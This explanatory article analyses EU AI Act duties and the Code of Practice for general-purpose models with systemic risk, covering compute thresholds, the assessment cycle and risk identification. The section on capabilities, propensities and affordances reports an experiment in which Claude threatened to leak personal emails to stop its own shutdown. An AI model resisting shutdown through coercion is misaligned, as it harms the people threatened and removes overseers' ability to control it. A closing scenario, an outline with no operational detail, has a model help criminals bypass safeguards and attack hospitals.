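# Continuous identification and mitigation of systemic risks by providers of general-purpose AI models

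## What EU law requires of providers, and which models it covers

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models to look for and reduce large-scale dangers from those models. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The duty begins while the company is developing the model and continues after release. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in detail how a company can meet this duty.

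The EU's AI Act requires the provider, roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, to search for risks before anything has gone wrong and to keep searching. Much of the law on dangerous products relies on the prospect of paying damages after someone is hurt to give manufacturers a reason to take care. On its own, that approach works reasonably well when harms are small, frequent and easy to trace, but badly for the harms at issue here. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists among them loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, damage to their fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear material. No company could pay for the damage from an epidemic, and there may be no series of smaller accidents to learn from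 first.

### Risk and systemic risk

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Act gives no formula for combining them. If they are multiplied, a yearly chance of one in ten thousand that an accident kills ten thousand people counts the same as one certain death a year. A provider or regulator may want to treat the first as much worse, and the definition does not forbid this. Either way, the provider needs to estimate both probability and severity.

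Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

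A chatbot that invents a train time fails this test, since far weaker models make the same mistake. Expert-level help with making a pathogen more contagious would probably pass, provided that only the most advanced models can give it. As ordinary models catch up, a risk may stop being specific to the most advanced models even though it is just as dangerous as before.

The term "systemic risk" may confuse readers who know it from the scientific literature. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "systemic risks" for the broad social effects of widespread AI use, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. It treats malicious use and malfunctions separately, so help with a biological weapon, which is a systemic risk under the Act, is a malicious-use risk in the Report.

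### The compute threshold

The EU AI Act sets a computing threshold because the definition alone would make it hard to tell which models count. *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications. The Act calls a model in this class a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The European Commission's web page for providers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, gives a threshold of 10^23 operations, a hundredth as much, for a model that generates language to count as general-purpose. Providers of models above this lower threshold must provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, and providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties.

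Researchers usually estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 arises because, for every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it.

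For a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) trained on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13), the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, ten percent below the threshold. The same model would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. The count is cumulative and, under recital 111 of the Act, includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If those add another 1.5 × 10^24 operations, the total comes to 1.05 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to whether it reaches the threshold, because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the formula counts only that fraction. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, would need about 33 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

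The provider has to make this calculation early. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must notify the Commission within two weeks after the condition is met or "it becomes known that it will be met". According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the Commission's guidelines mean that providers should estimate the compute before they start a large training run, and notify if the estimate reaches the threshold. A company that plans to train the model above on 17 trillion tokens can calculate the total (1.02 × 10^25) before training starts, so the notification can come months before the model is finished.

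A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that no one has notified, or one below the threshold. In an older set of questions and answers, the Commission summarised the criteria for designation as capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons.

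Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission does not appear to have published the list yet, since it is on neither its page about the obligations nor its page about Article 52. In July 2025, the chairs who drafted the safety part of the Code of Practice named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples, but their examples have no legal force. Without the list, outsiders have to use estimates of training compute to infer which models the duties cover, because companies seldom publish the actual figures.

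### Is the threshold too low?

The same chairs think the 10^25 threshold will soon cover far too many models. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. The numbers of providers and models aren't directly comparable, since one company may well have a dozen models above the threshold. Even so, the threshold is clearly becoming too broad, because it stays fixed while the definition of systemic risk moves with the most advanced models.

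The chairs proposed updating the number, giving providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, exploring thresholds that take capabilities into account, and announcing that the Commission will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, was short of staff, and the chairs worried that it would struggle to read risk reports for hundreds of models. They wanted its safety unit expanded to 100 people.

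One argument against raising the threshold is that training methods improve, so 10^25 operations now produce a more capable model than they did when legislators chose the figure. If a model trained with that much compute deserved scrutiny then, one trained with the same amount today presumably deserves at least as much, even if other companies have since built more capable ones. This seems right about absolute danger, but the Act's definition compares each model with the best ones and leaves absolute danger out. The objection is also weaker because the Commission can designate individual models, so it could raise the general threshold and still cover a smaller model that worried it.

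France and Germany have also pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, while experts including Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's MLex report *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold on its own initiative by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that by April the Commission still had not committed itself to an update, although tens of models looked set to pass the threshold in the following months. The threshold remains 10^25, and the Commission's page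 for providers describes it as "currently under review".

### The four duties, and where "continuously" comes from

For a provider with a model in the class, the core of the law is short. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* contains four duties:

- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and a record of it;
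- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report relevant information about them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 of the AI Act sets no schedule, no method for estimating a risk and no level at which a risk becomes acceptable. It also doesn't contain the word "continuously", which comes from recital 114 in the Act's explanatory preamble. According to that recital, providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, for example through risk-management policies, monitoring after release and measures along the model's entire lifecycle. Recital 115 adds that cybersecurity should also cover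 the lifecycle where appropriate, and mentions leaks, theft and unauthorised release of models.

Article 55 itself seems to require more than one thorough assessment before release. A provider could in principle argue otherwise, because recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties by themselves. But the article covers risks from development and use as well as from release, and a company can hardly assess how people use a model before they have begun to use it. The duty to track incidents also suggests that assessment must continue after release. The binding text does not specify how often or how thoroughly a provider must reassess risks. The Code fills most of this gap, with lighter checks throughout a model's life and a full assessment at least before release.

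### Who wrote the Code, and who signed it

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code of Practice, which began in July 2024. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part, through three rounds of consultation, 40 workshops and over 1,600 written submissions. The Code of Practice has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" for short) concerns only models with systemic risk. The Commission and the member states later confirmed that the Code of Practice is an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance.

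Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed all three chapters of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the systemic-risk duties, so it had to show by other means that it met the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

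The Commission says that the Code of Practice creates no new obligations and only helps providers meet those they already have. Both sides are partly right. The safety chapter sets deadlines, documents and procedures that are not in Article 55, so a company that signs takes on a good deal of specific work. But the Code does not bind Meta, which has not signed it. Meta must still comply with Article 55 if it offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Under Article 55(2), a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The obvious way to do this is to compare its own measures with the Code's, point by point, and justify the differences. A provider that refuses to sign can therefore choose its own methods, but must persuade the Commission case by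 case that they are adequate.

### What a signature is worth in law

Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Only compliance with such a standard gives a provider a "presumption of conformity", and only for the duties the standard covers. Compliance with the Code does not bring this presumption, though it is a common mistake to think it does.

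A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Following the Code gives a company good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that evidence insufficient. The difference may be smaller in day-to-day supervision, because the Commission has said that it will focus on monitoring adherence to the Code for companies that adhere to it. No company can yet rely on a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, because the Commission had not yet requested any, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service that was updated in October 2026.

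The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 EU law amending the Act, removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". That power, in the original Article 56(6), might have brought the Code closer to binding law, including for companies that had refused it. Under the new paragraph, the Commission assesses whether codes cover the obligations, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the board of member states, and publishes its view of their adequacy. The Omnibus did not change Articles 51, 52 or 55, so the threshold, the notification procedure, the four duties and the rule on presumption remain as adopted in 2024.

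It also left the timetable for these providers unchanged, although it postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office had no power to fine anyone, and it promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

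## How the assessment cycle runs over a model's life

Measure 1.2 of the Code requires signatories to run two linked processes. The first is a continuous loop of quick tests, monitoring and repairs that lasts as long as the model is in development or on the market. The second is a full assessment, which signatories must complete before release and repeat when its conclusions may no longer hold. A full assessment takes weeks of specialist work, so it can't be run every day. The quick tests and monitoring help signatories notice when the last full assessment is out of date.

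A company's duties apply from the start of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge mass of data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the same company later fine-tunes the model, it is legally still the same model, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). So a company can't escape its existing duties by renaming an upgrade. This rule can also reduce its work, because a new model always needs a full assessment before release, whereas an upgrade needs one only if the change is big enough to undermine the reasons for thinking the model acceptably safe.

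### The continuous loop

The company runs the quick tests at trigger points that it chooses in advance. It can define these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power the model uses to answer) or affordances (what the model has to work with, such as a web browser). A company planning a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations might test the model after every 10^25 operations, before its own staff start using it, and once a month after release. These tests can be fully automatic and need not meet the standards of rigour that apply to evaluations in a full assessment.

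A trigger point is part of a company's own testing schedule, and passing one does not change which rules apply. Trigger points are easy to confuse with the Act's compute threshold. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) wrongly describes them as computing thresholds at which further legal duties begin.

The Code sets no minimum number of trigger points. The company has to describe and justify its choice, and it can let the schedule depend on how fast its models improve. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the company to run "early warning evaluations" more often if progress is reducing its safety buffer.

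Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, argues in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that quick tests are enough early in training. He thinks little is going on at that stage, so a company that runs some easy benchmarks every now and then can be sure that there is not too much new risk. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, recommends a similar approach to deciding which models should count as posing systemic risk. He would reserve the expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or will go into high-risk uses. But he also warns that a model with unremarkable general scores can still have dangerous tendencies. If he is right, a company that runs only general benchmarks at its trigger points will miss some of the changes it is looking for and should add at least a few tests aimed at particular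 dangers.

After release, the company has two more sources of information. One is post-market monitoring, which runs from a model's release until its withdrawal. The other is information about serious incidents, events in which a model leads to one of the grave harms listed in the Act. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office explained how data on actual use can complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The company must adjust its safeguards as this information comes in, and it doesn't have to wait for a full assessment before making a repair, such as fixing a broken filter.

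### From quick tests to a full assessment

If something looks wrong, the company can either extend its testing or go straight to a full assessment. Suppose a model's score on a quick cybersecurity benchmark jumps from 30% to 45% between two trigger points. A sensible company would first test the model on harder, more realistic tasks to find out whether it has really become more capable. If the model can now do things the company had assumed it couldn't, a full assessment should follow.

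The full assessment has four steps. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safety or security measures and has to start again from identification. A fix can change the model in unexpected ways, and the decision now depends on a safeguard that nobody has assessed. The company may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

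A company must carry out a full assessment before release, whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and whenever a routine six-month report is due. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarised the full assessment as a process for major deployment decisions such as a release or a significant update. However, the six-month rule can require one even when the company has no such decision to make.

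The rules are looser before release. The company may proceed with development and use only if it finds the risks acceptable, but the rules set no fixed date for a full assessment during training. A company could use a powerful model internally for months based on its quick tests and its own interpretation of the results.

### The Framework and its yearly review

The Framework is the company's written account of how it assesses and mitigates systemic risks across all its models. It describes the company's current and planned measures, and lists the trigger points with the reasons for choosing them. It also explains how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, including the capability levels it uses and its forecasts of when its models will reach the next level. It must also cover who inside the company is responsible for what, whether governments or other outsiders have any influence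 on decisions to proceed, and how the company will update the Framework.

A company must confirm its Framework, which means obtaining the internal approvals its own rules require, within four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of confirming it.

The company assesses the Framework every 12 months, counting from release. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework has become inadequate or that the company is failing to follow it. Such grounds can include a change in how the company develops models, a serious incident, or a safeguard that is becoming less effective.

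The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the company asks whether its processes suit the risks of its models, as they are now and as it expects to develop, sell and use them over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists every departure from the Framework since the last assessment, with reasons, and identifies what it must do to keep following the Framework. If it sees a risk of further departures, it must draw up a plan to remedy them.

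A company can pass one part of the assessment and fail the other. If its Framework promises a cybersecurity test after every 10^25 training operations and the company skipped one, it has an adherence problem, even if the Framework is good. If the company followed the Framework fully but plans to release agents that work unattended for days, and its tests cover only short conversations, the Framework is inadequate. The Code requires the company to give the AI Office the updated Framework but not the assessment itself, so the regulator may have to ask for the list of departures from the Framework.

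Each update to the Framework or a Model Report needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the document changed. These records are the Code's main evidence that the process is improving, but they are rather weak evidence. A new version number proves only that something changed, and the description of "how and why" can be very general. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that readers could not fully identify 64% of the material changes to company frameworks from the companies' own accounts. The AI Office is in a better position than the public because it receives every version and can compare them line by line.

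### When a Model Report needs updating

The Model Report tells the AI Office what the company found out about one model and why it considers the risks acceptable. The company must update it if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". Measure 7.6 gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions under which the company itself said its justification would fail has come about.
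- The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through more training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or a near miss, a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, has involved this model or a similar one.
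- Outside developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because researchers have found much better ways of testing.

A company may need to update its assessment even if it has not changed its model. An accident with a competitor's similar model may be reason enough, and so may a new testing method that reveals abilities the old tests missed.

If the company makes a deliberate change that calls for an update, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. In all other cases, it should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for it. This difference makes sense because a company can control when it releases an upgrade, but not when an accident happens or someone else makes a discovery.

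The company must also give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable ones on the market. It need not do so if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an already assessed one for every identified risk.

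A material change already requires an update, and the six-month rule also covers smaller changes, because its exception for unchanged models does not contain the word "materially". A company that has made ten small adjustments, none of which required an update by itself, still has to report after six months. The rule is weaker for companies that release models quickly. A company that releases a more capable model every five months may never owe a routine report, because each model soon stops being among the company's most capable.

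### A worked timeline

A hypothetical company about to release its first model with systemic risk notifies the Commission on Monday 15 March 2027. Given the two-week limit for notifying, it must have learned on 1 March or later that the model would cross the compute threshold.

The company must confirm the Framework by 12 April, four weeks after notification, and by 18 May, two weeks before the planned release on 1 June. It has to meet both deadlines, so the earlier one applies. The two-week rule sets the deadline only for a company that releases its model less than six weeks after notification. The company confirms the Framework on 12 April and has until 19 April to give the AI Office access, counting Monday to Friday and ignoring public holidays.

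The company must complete the full assessment before release on 1 June. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Tests that begin on Monday 3 May would end on Friday 28 May, leaving one working day for the decision and no time to fix anything. A prudent company would start in April or earlier. The Model Report is due by release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the complete report up to 15 business days late, by 22 June, provided that it supplies an interim version with its main justification without delay. Even then, it must complete the assessment before release.

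The company wants to let the model run programs on remote computers starting on 15 September. This is a deliberate change, and the Code lists new tools as an example of what can alter a model's affordances. Assuming the change is material, the company must complete another full assessment and update the report by 14 September. It may reuse any work the new tools don't affect, perhaps including much of its work on chemical weapons, but reusing the cyberattack tests would be hard to justify.

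| Latest date | What the company must do | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2027 | Confirm the Framework | Four weeks after notification |
| 19 April 2027 | Give the AI Office the Framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| 31 May 2027 | Finish the full assessment | Before release on 1 June |
| 1 June 2027 | Give the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of release |
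| 14 September 2027 | Finish the assessment and report on the new tools | Before the change reaches the market |
| 21 September 2027 | Give the AI Office the updated report | Five business days after confirmation on 14 September |
| 14 March 2028 | Give the AI Office the next routine report | Six months after the last report, if it sent that one on 14 September |
| 1 June 2028 | Assess the Framework | Twelve months after release |

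Without the new tools, the first routine report would have been due on 1 December 2027, six months after release. The September update replaces that report, so the next one is due on 14 March 2028. This is the natural reading of "at least every six months", though the Code does not state it explicitly, because the September update must be based on a full assessment and bring the whole report up to date. If the company used all five business days and sent the update on 21 September, the next report would be due on 21 March.

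The company also need not send the March report if the model has not changed at all since September, or if a more capable successor will be out before mid-April. The due date of the Framework assessment does not change, because its 12 months run from the release. The new tools would bring it forward only if they revealed a problem with the Framework itself, for example that none of its trigger points relates to tools.

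### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Companies often release a family of models of different sizes. Examining the smallest as closely as the largest would be wasteful, so the Code contains an exemption. Campos gives the example of Anthropic training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them.

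The company starts from a safe reference model, normally one that has passed a full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The company must know this model well, which the Code assumes if the company developed it, and must have no other reason to doubt that the model's risks are acceptable. A model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even if it never had a full assessment. This was convenient for the transition, but it means a comparison may rest on a model that nobody has examined to the Code's standard.

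The new model must then meet three conditions, which the company checks separately for each systemic risk:

1. After looking for risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. On light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially increase the risk.
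3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it is.

If the model passes, the company does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers the free access that the Code otherwise requires after release. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. That is a long time if the reference model turns out to be dangerous. But an incident with the reference model may also be grounds for updating the smaller model's report, and in that case the company should act much sooner.

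The allowance for minor increases creates a more serious problem, because small increases add up. Suppose a fully assessed model solves 40% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, and the company treats a gain of three percentage points as minor. If it compares each new model with the one before, the next four could score 43%, 46%, 49% and 52%. Each gain would count as minor, but the last model would be 12 points above the only one that had the complete set of tests. Appendix 2 does not clearly forbid this, since a model that has qualified through a comparison can apparently become the reference for the next one. The six-month report would not help either, because a model that counts as similarly safe for every risk doesn't need one.

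The same can happen to a single product. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in its programming interface for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. Someone who compared each release only with the one before it could easily have underestimated the total change. The obvious remedy is to compare every new model with the last one that was fully assessed. In the example, the company would then have noticed a six-point gain at the second step.

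### Can a company set its own pace?

A sceptic could say a company in a hurry can always find a reading of the Code that lets it carry on. The company chooses the trigger points and decides whether a change is material and whether it has reasonable grounds to doubt its earlier conclusions. Abraham and Bucknall criticise current rules for using terms such as "material" change without clearly defining when a company must disclose or test again.

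The Code's glossary narrows "appropriate" somewhat, to measures that are suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether they follow best practice, the state of the art or something newer. The AI Office can apply this standard, but it is partly circular, because best practice means whatever providers accept as best. If they all test rarely, rare testing may pass as best practice. "Reasonable grounds" has a different weakness, since a company that looks less will find fewer grounds. The duty to monitor continuously is supposed to prevent this, but the company has considerable freedom in how it monitors.

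The fixed deadlines answer the objection best when the company is planning a release or a material upgrade, since it can't lawfully release first and do the assessment afterwards, and worst when it unexpectedly learns of a problem. Suppose that in October 2027 the company in the timeline learns of a simple trick that bypasses its model's safeguards. It must respond to the danger, but it has no fixed deadline for finishing a new assessment and report, only "a reasonable amount of time". For serious incidents, by contrast, the Code sets reporting deadlines of between two and fifteen days.

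Much therefore depends on interpretation. According to one of the Code's recitals, its measures should be read in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that splits a large upgrade into six small ones, so that none seems material, may comply with the wording of Measure 7.6, but it clearly defeats that purpose. Campos makes the related point that a single measure is harder to game because the Code's detailed measures all serve broader commitments. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of another part of the Code, also considers the purpose of the rules alongside their wording and context, and applies the principle that EU law should have practical effect. But it also applies the principle of proportionality, which a company can invoke to argue for doing less.

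A rule of interpretation has little force unless someone outside the company applies it. The AI Office has had the power to do so since August 2026, and companies must keep records of their key decisions in case it requests them. The Office can also make the vague terms more precise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may issue guidance on the Code's concepts and will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should take place by the summer of 2027.

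Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with measurable triggers. A large enough shift in capabilities or in how often the model refuses requests would lead to a full re-evaluation. A smaller drift in behaviour would lead to updated documentation, and a change to components such as tools or filters would lead to a logged disclosure. They admit that companies might then optimise for the chosen tests while their models drift in other ways. Adding numerical triggers to the present rules would still be an improvement, as long as the company keeps its general duty to act on any other sign of danger. To stop small changes from adding up unnoticed, the AI Office would also have to require companies to measure each change from the last complete assessment.

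## Identifying systemic risks

A full assessment begins with a list of the ways the model could cause large-scale harm. The company will not test for, estimate or build safeguards against a risk that it leaves off this list. Measure 2.1 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, requires signatories to search for risks through a structured process and keep those that meet the legal definition of a systemic risk. They must also include four risks that the Code names, regardless of what the search finds.

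### From candidate risks to systemic risks

The company first lists possible risks of five broad types: risks to people's health, to their safety, to their fundamental rights, to public security and to society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 adds examples that the company must draw on, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental harm, concentration of power, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. The types overlap, but this matters little because the aim at this stage is to avoid missing any risk.

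The company must consider three kinds of information. The first is research that does not concern a particular model, such as literature reviews, forecasts and interviews with experts or affected people. The second is what the company knows about its own model and similar ones, including incidents and near misses. The third is relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel and bodies it has endorsed. Under a recital on precaution, signatories should also extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends, so a risk can belong on the list before anyone has the data to assess it completely.

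Published catalogues make systemic risks easier to identify. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorted the risks described in 86 papers into 13 categories and identified 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories include power, fundamental rights, warfare and irreversible change, and *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) presents them in a table. The taxonomy did not assess how plausible each risk is, so a company can use it to add risks to its list but not to decide which to remove.

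The company then examines the nature of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.2 gives three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65) of the Act, and six contributing ones, which inform the decision but do not settle it. Under the contributing characteristics, a risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with the model's capabilities or reach, develops faster than people can respond, triggers other risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to do disproportionate damage. It is a little odd that irreversibility and cascading effects are only contributing characteristics, since *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems and found both among the central ideas. The Code makes them secondary because the Act's definition does not mention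 them.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and circumstances of use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts an experiment by Anthropic that involved all three kinds. Anthropic gave its model Claude access to the emails of a simulated company and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that managers planned to shut the model down. Claude threatened to disclose personal information it had found in the emails unless the managers cancelled the shutdown.

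The model needed the capabilities to find the information and compose an effective threat, the propensity to use them to resist a shutdown, and an affordance, in this case access to email. Without any one of the three, it would not have made this threat. The distinction matters in practice because a company can cut off email access in minutes, while changing a propensity may take weeks of training and may not work. It also explains why new tools alone can make a model more dangerous.

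### A worked example: concentration of power

Suppose a new model can do much of a large organisation's office work without supervision. The leaders of a government or company could then manage without many of the employees whose cooperation they now need, including those who would refuse an unlawful order. Concentration of power is one of the examples of risks in Appendix 1.1, so the model's provider has to consider it. Whether the risk is systemic depends on the three essential characteristics.

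The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings of this condition. Suppose older models can do 10% of a ministry's tasks without supervision and the new model can do 50%.

- If "risk" means a whole category, the candidate fails, because people can already use older models to concentrate power, for instance through automated surveillance.
- If it means the level of risk, the candidate probably passes, because the new model makes the harm much more likely or more severe.
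- If the capability only has to be present in the most advanced models, and other models may share it, the candidate passes easily.

Hacker and colleagues would like a broader rule, but conclude that the second reading fits the current law best. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and one of its recitals describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities. They seem right, not least because the first reading would exclude almost every risk. Older models also give some help with cyberattacks, for example. But nobody has said how large the increase must be. If older models could do 40% of the ministry's tasks, two careful companies might well disagree about whether the increase was large enough.

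The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. On a narrow reading, this covers a firm that uses the model to dominate an industry, but perhaps not a government that uses it to sideline its civil service. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market. The definition partly supports this reading, since it includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as possible causes of the impact.

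Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, as it can if hundreds of companies and public authorities build on the model. But a provider might gain power by keeping its best model to itself. The candidate risk would then seem to fail this condition, because nothing would spread through other companies' products, even though the danger might be greater.

For a widely sold model, concentration of power is probably a systemic risk, but a company that wanted to avoid the work could still defend the opposite conclusion at any of the three steps. One of the Code's recitals limits this freedom somewhat. It requires signatories, when in doubt, to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm as well as the legal definition. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes a stricter default, under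 which a developer could exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and would have to document the reasons. Scientists have not reached such agreement about concentration of power, so it would stay on the list under this rule.

### The four risks on every list

The company does not apply the three conditions to the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4:

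- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to develop or obtain such weapons.
- **Loss of control.** People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
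- **Harmful manipulation.** The model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

The Code's category of harmful manipulation covers a campaign of personalised conversations with a million voters, but not a chatbot that talks one customer into an expensive subscription. A company whose model is bad at biology must still list the biological risk. The Code allows scrutiny in proportion to the risk, so the company can keep its analysis short, but it must give the AI Office some reason to believe that the model is bad at biology.

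### Risk scenarios

"Cyber offence" is too vague to test. Measure 2.2 therefore requires the company to develop risk scenarios for every risk on its list, in an appropriate number and level of detail. Campos and colleagues recommend breaking each path to harm into separate, measurable steps and giving priority to the most severe and probable paths. A short scenario for cyber offence might run as follows:

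1. Five criminals with ordinary programming skills gain access to the model and get around its safeguards.
2. With the model's help, they find an unknown flaw in remote-access software that many European hospitals use.
3. The model writes a working program that exploits the flaw.
4. The criminals break into the networks of 20 hospitals before the software's maker can distribute a repair.
5. They lock the patient records and demand a ransom, and the hospitals cancel most operations for two weeks.

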